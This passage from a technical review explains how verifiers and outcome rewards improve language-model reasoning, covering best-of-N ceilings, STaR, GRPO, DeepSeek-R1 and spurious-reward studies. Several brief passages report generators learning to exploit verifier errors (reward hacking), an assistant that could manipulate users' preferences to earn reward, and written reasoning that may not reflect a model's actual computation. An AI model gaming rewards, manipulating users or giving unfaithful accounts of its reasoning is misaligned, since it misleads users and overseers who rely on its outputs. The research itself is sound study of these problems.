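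To choose among solutions, a step verifier has to combine its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score instead.

The two rules can select different solutions, for example when one solution has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, and another has ten steps that each score 0.93.

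| Rule | Three-step solution | Ten-step solution | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.48 | Three-step |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.93 | Ten-step |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.93 | Ten-step |

Multiplying the step scores lets small doubts accumulate over a long solution. That is right if the scores are accurate probabilities, but if the verifier never gives a sound step more than 0.93, the product penalises long solutions merely for their length. Using the minimum step score avoids this, but a solution with ten slightly doubtful steps then scores no lower than a solution with one.

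Averaging or summing step scores is riskier when every step must be correct. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) points out that a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time gets 99 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A generator rewarded for its average step score can therefore earn a high reward for solutions that are invalid because a few steps are wrong.

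Whether it makes sense to multiply the step scores also depends on what the labels mean. Uesato and colleagues labelled whether *all steps so far* were correct, so the score after the last step already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the chance of an early error several times. Scores trained on continuations estimate whether the solution can still succeed, so their product isn't the probability that every step is correct.

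### When final answers are enough

On hard problems, most attempts fail, so learning that another one failed adds little information. If 95% of attempts are wrong, the verdict "wrong" carries about 0.07 bits (−log₂ 0.95). Learning which of ten equally likely steps contained the first error adds another 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues say this likely explains their result, since a verifier trained on outcomes has to infer where each solution went wrong.

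In Emadi's theory, judging an early step from the final answer gets harder as solutions get longer. An early mistake affects the answer only through the steps that follow, and each of those can blur the difference between a good start and a bad one. If each step preserves a fraction η of that statistical difference, the number of examples needed to judge a step k steps from the end grows roughly as 1/ηᵏ. With η = 0.85, ten more steps multiply the number by about five.

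His worked example is a 50-stage semiconductor production line where 10,000 finished wafers have been tested. With η = 0.85 and a plausible signal strength, the tests can reveal faults up to about 47 stages back, so the line needs at least one intermediate inspection. With η = 0.90, the range is 72 stages, so final testing is enough. Doubling the number of wafers extends the range by only about four stages when η is 0.85. Sampling many continuations from the same point also has limited value because their results are correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.1, no number of them gives more information than ten independent ones.

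Emadi acknowledges that outcome labels are enough under other conditions. He cites a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that the two kinds of supervision differ by at most a polynomial factor in the number of examples they need, as long as the training data covers the situations a better generator would reach. In his own model, that coverage gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer.

Emadi's limit may not apply strongly to language models that judge mathematics. It concerns a learner that infers which steps are good only from outcomes, but a pretrained model may already recognise that 4 × 24 is not 86. DeepMind's outcome verifier seems to have used such knowledge. The value of η also depends on the task. An uncorrected arithmetic slip usually carries through to the answer, so η may be close to 1. If a generator often corrects its own slips, η would be lower and final answers would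 be less informative about its early steps, but those slips would also reduce its accuracy less.

### What a step verifier can guarantee

*Verify to Amplify* analyses how to learn a step verifier while a generator responds to its verdicts. Because the generator's solutions change as the verifier does, the theory doesn't assume that they come from a fixed source. After each solution, an expert points out the first error, if there was one, to train the verifier. The paper works out the lowest upper limit that can be guaranteed on the verifier's total mistakes, given a cap on how many wrong steps it may accept. For some classes of verifier, raising that cap by one prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrongful rejections.

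It also proves that a verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one, provided the generator has at least a small chance of producing a correct next step. For example, a generator that gets each step right only 10% of the time would solve a ten-step problem about once in ten billion attempts. If it could try each step up to 50 times and keep the first version that a perfect verifier accepts, it would succeed about 95% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejected half of the correct steps, the generator would need only twice as many tries for about the same result. But if the verifier accepted every correct step and just 1% of wrong ones, success with 50 tries would fall to about 41%, because the generator produces nine wrong steps for every correct one and a single accepted error spoils the solution.

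This is why the paper treats accepting a wrong step as the more serious mistake. It also proves that a verifier trained on a fixed record of an expert's interactions with the generator can make many more such mistakes than one trained on the solutions that arise from its own verdicts. The guarantees assume that some verifier in the class considered agrees with the expert on every step, and that the expert can judge each step from what precedes it. They also cover only validity, so a verifier could accept a long series of true statements that never gets closer to the answer.

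### Checking steps by rule

A trained step verifier makes mistakes, but in some fields a program can check the steps instead. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) did this in *Beyond Outcome Verification* for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers of medical evidence judge whether flaws in a study could have distorted its results. Published guidelines define the criteria and how individual findings lead to an overall rating, so fixed rules can check each step the model takes. Rewarding these steps raised F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found, by up to 6.5% compared with rewarding only the final rating. The model's step-level decisions also agreed much better with its final ratings.

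A chess experiment shows more directly that outcome rewards can make reasoning worse. Researchers first taught a model to state its claims about a position in a fixed format, so that a program could check each claim against a chess engine's analysis. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the choice of move improved the moves but increased the error in the model's estimates of its winning chances by up to 112%. Rewarding correct claims as well kept the improvement in moves and reduced the error in those estimates by up to 30%. The same researchers found that outcome rewards improved answers to mathematics problems but made the arithmetic in individual steps less accurate.

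Rule-based checks only cover what a program can verify. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives its checks from the declared types of the operations in a program. These checks need no labels, but they can't catch an output that has the right type and the wrong content. When a model answers questions from documents, a supervisor has to check whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most research on step verifiers still concerns formal reasoning, so its method uses a trained verifier instead of rules to judge both the logic and the support for each step.

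### The cost of step labels and the case for outcome rewards

Lightman and colleagues collected over a million step labels to obtain 800,000 usable ones, and every label required someone who could follow competition mathematics. Their outcome verifier needed only an answer key and no human labels. Uesato and colleagues similarly report that, for generators, supplying a final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while supplying a worked solution takes hundreds.

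Outcome labels can also provide some of the benefits of process supervision. When Uesato and colleagues trained a generator to satisfy their outcome verifier instead of matching the answer key, the share of its correct answers that had faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *BioPRM* (2026), which applies step verifiers to laboratory protocols, notes that a suitably designed verifier can derive step scores from outcome labels alone. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this.

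A trained step verifier may become less useful as the generator improves. Wang and colleagues used theirs as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, and raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome verifier supplied the reward. They did not try rewarding the model directly from the answer key. The step verifier had been better than a majority vote at choosing among the model's answers, but after this training it was worse, 41.1% to 42.3%. They conclude that it was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites other researchers' finding that existing step verifiers typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH and do worse than general language models asked to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that generators can learn to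 exploit a step verifier's errors, and it advises against relying on one as the main reward.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision when the result can be tested reliably and completely, and process supervision otherwise. This advice fits most of the evidence from mathematics and explains why developers could train DeepSeek-R1-Zero by checking final answers. It also means that step labels are most needed in fields without an answer key, where they are hardest to get.

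Safety is another argument for process supervision. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by influencing them to want things that are easier to provide. If people judge each action by itself, the assistant gets no reward for an action's later effect on what users want. Lightman and colleagues add that step labels reward reasoning that people endorse, and that in their experiments these labels improved the verifier, so the safety benefit did not reduce performance. Both arguments depend on people being able to judge the steps. They also apply only to the reasoning that a model writes down, which, as Uesato and colleagues caution, may not match the computation that produces its answer.

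## How does a supervisor's verdict make a system's answers better?

A supervisor's verdicts can improve a system's answers in three ways: selection, training on accepted answers, and reinforcement learning. Selection's limits are the easiest to calculate.

### Selecting from many attempts

If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At least one is therefore correct with probability

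1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*Coverage*, or *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being correct on every problem, coverage is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty.

Coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, grows more slowly with extra attempts when some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them, but they cover only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. Drawing some attempts from a second model, Gemma-7B, would have added about 5 percentage points if the two models failed independently, but it added only 1.6 because they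 mostly fail on the same problems.

A correct attempt only helps if the supervisor can pick it out. Suppose the system returns a random answer from those the supervisor accepts. Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the supervisor's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) is

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose a system answers correctly 10% of the time (p = 0.1), and its supervisor accepts 90% of correct answers (TPR = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (FPR = 0.1). In 1,000 attempts, the supervisor accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts would add correct and wrong answers to the accepted set in the same proportion, so they can't raise the system's accuracy above 50%.

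For a limited number of attempts, Iyengar multiplies this ceiling by the probability that the supervisor accepts at least one answer. In the example, it accepts 18% of attempts, which gives these results:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | System returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

When the system makes only one attempt, the supervisor makes results slightly worse, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other answer to use instead. Iyengar found the same effect in AI agents repairing real software faults. With one attempt per fault, returning only repairs that a model judged likely to work lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

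An attempt in the example starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being correct. Acceptance multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, which is 9, giving even odds, or a ceiling of 50%. Reducing the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling to 91%, while accepting every correct answer would raise it only to 53%. More attempts can make up for false negatives but not for false positives. This difference doesn't show up in J, which is 0.8 both for this supervisor and for one that accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and so has a ceiling of 100%.

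Many systems return the answer with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy then approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Choosing Weaver's top-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than a single verdict from one judge (46–49%). A few wrong answers with very high scores are enough to cause this.

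Without a supervisor, a system can return its most common answer. More attempts then only identify that answer more reliably, so accuracy stalls at the share of problems where the most common answer is right, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. On MATH, Iyengar found that majority voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 98%. V and colleagues cite evidence that extra computation on each question helps more with a verifier than without one, and that this advantage grows with the amount of computation.

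### Testing the ceiling

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-N assume an accurate supervisor. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined what happens when the supervisor is inaccurate. Their supervisor was the few tests supplied with each task in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They judged correctness using extended versions of both sets, which include many more tests. For example, one generated program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

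The researchers generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task with each model. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. The models and benchmarks are now old, but the limit itself follows from the formula and does not depend on them.

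Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong answers. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a faulty one that passes the tests is worth −4, and returning nothing is worth 0. Using accepted programs is then better than returning nothing only if more than 80% of them are correct. With these values, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. This is because the models produce accepted solutions to easy tasks within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where a solution that passes is more likely to be a false positive. This risk rose much more steeply for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

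Iyengar reanalysed their data and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures the share of *wrong answers* that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of *accepted answers* that are wrong. Both patterns can be true. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, about 12% of its accepted answers are wrong. If another model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, only about 3% are.

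A supervisor's error rates therefore depend on which generator it judges, and developers have to measure them again when the generator changes. A supervisor that gives scores is easier to adapt than a set of tests because developers can adjust the passing threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19.

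Asking for more verdicts raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it increases the ratio of true to false acceptances. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, choosing a judge at random from eight each time. On MATH-500, acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra verdicts did not help there because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and with 64 attempts per question the system was right 4.8 percentage points more often.

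### Training on accepted answers

Selection has to start again with every new question, but training can build the improvement into the generator. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", did this with thousands of questions that had known answers but no worked reasoning. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model about ten worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for each question.
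2. Keep only the attempts whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those attempts.
4. Let the newly trained model attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

Starting from the original model each time reduces overfitting. Many later developers sample several attempts per question and keep the correct ones, a method called *rejection sampling*.

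The weakness is in the second step, which discards every question the model gets wrong, so the next version learns only from problems that the last one could already solve. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model eventually stopped solving new problems. Their remedy, *rationalization*, was to give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. For a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out, the hint marked "grocery cart" as correct. The researchers then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had reached the answer unaided.

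They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the trained model reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning and 73.0% for a model thirty times larger. Accuracy improved more on adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, even with examples of the working, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums right overall.

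The answer key is a weak filter for such questions because one guess in five passes. Rationalization can make this worse, since a model that has been given the answer may justify it instead of deriving it.

The formula for the selection ceiling also gives the share of correct answers in the training data. With p = 0.1, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, half of the answers kept for training would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits the ability of weak models with imperfect verifiers to produce useful training data, but they did not test it.

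### Learning from failures as well as successes

Zelikman and colleagues show that their method approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Failed attempts drop out of the calculation because their reward is 0, so the model learns from its successes but isn't directly trained to avoid its failures. If each reward is instead measured against the average, failures count as negative and the model is directly trained to avoid them too.

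*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, makes this comparison within a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The generator writes several answers, the supervisor gives each a reward r, and the algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

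- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The two positive values and the six negative ones sum to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and each of the others would have −0.38. If seven were correct, the one incorrect answer would have an advantage of −2.65. So the rarer result in a group has the stronger effect per answer.

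The generator learns nothing when all eight answers fail or all eight are correct, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the version of the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

Groups in which every answer gets the same verdict are common when problems are too hard or too easy. With 16 answers per question, a generator that succeeds 1% of the time produces a group with no correct answers in 85% of cases. At a 10% success rate, this falls to 19%. A generator that succeeds 99% of the time produces a group with only correct answers in 85% of cases. Developers therefore get the most from problems that the generator solves some of the time.

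The algorithm next adjusts the probability of each token. When the supervisor judges only the final answer, all tokens in an answer get the same advantage. The adjustment depends on the advantage multiplied by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The algorithm stops giving additional credit once this ratio passes a limit, which helps keep a single batch from changing the model too much. If the limit is 1.2, a token in a correct answer that began with a probability of 0.30 gets no additional credit for rising above 0.36. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

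An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model, about as large as the generator, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. That prediction is hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computing that a second model needs. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per question than other methods, because comparing those answers is the only source of the advantage.

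### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 models made this approach widely known. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The supervisor was a set of rules that compared a mathematical answer with the key or ran a program against tests. The developers avoided trained verifiers for these tasks because they had seen generators learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

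On the AIME 2024 competition, the average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, so selecting among answers still helped after training. The model's answers also grew much longer. Accuracy jumped when the developers doubled the maximum length from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens at step 8,200, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each question.

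R1 itself went through several stages, and its AIME accuracy changed as follows:

| Stage, in order | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| Training on accepted answers and other examples | 78.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with added preference rewards | 79.8% |

The third stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. To produce the reasoning examples, the developers sampled several answers to each question from the second-stage model and removed any that were incorrect, mixed languages or were hard to read. On AIME's 30 problems, the last two gains amount to roughly one problem and half a problem. The final stage helped more with general requests, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of such requests, from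 62.1% to 87.6%.

These figures show that verdicts on final answers can greatly improve a model's accuracy. They don't show whether the training created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Guo and colleagues credit the pretrained model with much of the potential.

### What each method costs and requires

| | Selection | Training on accepted answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
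| When the cost arises | With every question | During training | During training |
| What the supervisor needs | Accurate verdicts on new questions, with few false positives | Accurate verdicts on training questions | Fast verdicts on very many answers, and resistance to exploitation |
| What the generator needs | At least one correct answer | Some correct answers, or hints | Both correct and wrong answers to the same question |
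| Gain without the supervisor | None | Remains | Remains |

Selection requires more of the supervisor than the table may suggest, because users' questions rarely come with an answer key. It works best where the supervisor can check an answer without already knowing the correct one, such as by running tests or checking a formal proof.

Which method takes less computing depends on how often people use the system. Best-of-16 produces 15 more answers per question than a single attempt. R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million answers, which equals the extra answers best-of-16 would need for about 355,000 questions. This comparison leaves out the verdicts and the computing needed to update the model during training, and it assumes that both methods improve accuracy equally. A widely used service can answer that many questions quickly, and the trained model keeps its higher accuracy on later questions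 with no extra computing per question, provided its answers don't become much longer.

A system that selects among answers can use less of its budget by stopping at the first one the supervisor accepts, because that answer is as likely to be right as any other accepted answer to the same question. On programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget and kept the success rate about the same. Using the saved budget on questions that had no accepted answer yet raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

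Slow checks can limit reinforcement learning as much as inaccurate ones. Guo and colleagues used little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks when training R1 because each evaluation took too long, and R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks. Cursor has since based much of Composer 2.5's training on such tasks, so this obstacle was at least partly practical. Unreliable rewards are harder to deal with. In R1's final stage, the developers used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

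## Does this training add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

One explanation for gains like R1-Zero's is that the pretrained model could already write correct solutions but seldom did, and reinforcement learning made them more frequent. The other is that long or varied training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. If the first explanation is right, more reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable, but only on problems the pretrained model could already sometimes solve.

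The view that this training brings out existing abilities fits how the algorithms work, since they can only reward solutions that the model already produces. People who think it adds new abilities can point to systems that learned games such as Go by reinforcement learning and discovered strategies nobody had shown them. After thousands of small updates, the model may produce solutions that it would almost never have written at the start.

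### Why researchers count solutions over many attempts

Average accuracy rises whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones, so it can't distinguish between the two. Researchers instead compare the coverage, or pass@k, of the trained model with that of the *base model*, the same model before reinforcement learning. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, training didn't have to add the ability to solve it.

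The following invented example has two problems, and the two measures move in opposite directions.

| | Accuracy on problem A | Accuracy on problem B | Average accuracy | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Pass@k has weaknesses as a test of ability. In mathematics, a model with enough attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The result also depends on k, since even random tokens would spell out a proof given an astronomical number of attempts. And a model that fails 256 times may still be able to solve the problem, because a model that succeeds on 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing all 256.

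### Evidence that the base model sets the ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They tested each pair on six sets of problems and made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics with images.

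The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a training run done for the study, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

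Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model, as measured by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts a text, token by token. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because perplexity is an average, which can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

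With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new ways of reasoning while current reinforcement learning cannot. But DeepSeek-R1 was trained largely by reinforcement learning, on a much larger base model, so the comparison doesn't settle where the teacher's ways of reasoning came from.

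Two later papers support the same view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how well the base model does on them, and finds that training can destroy coverage of problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs the models tend to produce, not how they internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. This result covers only one kind of representation in one subject, so it can't rule out new abilities elsewhere.

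### Evidence that training can raise the ceiling

Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training on a narrow range of problems, and they left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. In *ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", researchers at Nvidia addressed this by training a small model for much longer than was usual, on logic puzzles, science and code as well as mathematics. They periodically updated the reference copy that the penalty keeps the model close to. They reported that the trained model solved some problems on which the starting model had failed at every attempt. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds after distillation, rather than to a freshly pretrained model.

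*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) questions whether pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is a good test of whether training adds abilities. Standard training samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. More practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. The overall score could therefore fall even if the model learns to solve some new problems, because it stops solving a larger number of others.

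Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the loss in coverage therefore came from training that added almost nothing to average accuracy.

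They then looked for new abilities in two ways. During standard training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number. Some of these changes would occur by chance even in an unchanged model, because a problem with a very low success rate may be solved in one set of attempts and not in the next. In a second, more convincing test, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes. (GRPO would learn nothing from eight failures, but in their formulation a wrong answer gets a reward of −1, so training can still make it less likely.) These results come from one model in one subject, but they suggest that the usual choice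 of training problems causes part of the loss that Yue and colleagues measured.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts, based on how strongly success on a long solution depends on the reliability of each step. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently. It completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes the long solution 12% of the time. It can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve in practice before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

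On this view, much of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that ordinary training on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and that it can make the model lose some of those solutions. Their evidence doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has a fixed limit, and the later experiments make such a limit less likely.

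### Random rewards that raised scores

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the verdicts may not need to be very accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and deliberately poor rewards. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 steps it had gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
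|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen models by coin flip gave them no information about correctness, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from such rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were based on the true answers. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the Qwen result.

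### Clipping that amplifies existing habits

GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so a reward assigned by coin flip is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, and the effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to *clipping*, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability.

With a clipping limit of 20%, a token whose probability has risen by more than 20% can only fall back, and one whose probability has fallen by more than 20% can only rise. For most tokens these corrections balance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 85%. Its probability can fall by 20%, to 68%, but it can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%. Clipping can therefore only correct it upwards, and over many training steps the model becomes more likely to produce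 the tokens it already strongly favours.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also got the model to write code without any training, by making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same method lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

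These experiments show that the coding habit accounts for only part of the gain. Training on wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score even when the researchers gave no reward to any response that used Python.

The evidence for clipping as the cause is more mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave steady improvement, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison and often found the opposite, with improvement when clipping was off and sometimes decline when it was on. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger. But that calculation ignores direction. Under random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, so a small effect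 that always points the same way could still matter over hundreds of steps. The conflicting runs are therefore a stronger objection to the clipping explanation than the size calculation is.

### Test problems seen during pretraining

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the test, a problem called *contamination*. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released later, Qwen reproduced none and correctly answered 2%. This difference is hard to explain unless Qwen saw the MATH-500 problems during pretraining.

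They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. With correct rewards, Qwen also came to score higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but Llama did not. The Qwen result supports the view that training can take a model beyond the base model's range, though 16 attempts is a much weaker test than the 128 or more that Yue and colleagues used.

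However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being pure calculation, with answers running to many decimal places. Exact answers were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit for close ones. A habit that helps a model with word problems might not help with these calculations, even if the model had memorised nothing.

Shao and colleagues ran a more natural test by also using AIME 2025, a competition written after all their models' training data had been collected. True rewards clearly worked best, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards had raised its score by 10.2 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, but smaller gains on AIME 2025 are what we would expect if the model's training data had included the older problems.

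*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers inside Qwen models that switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, because a model that had learned to reason better would produce the same pattern.

### How strong the model already is

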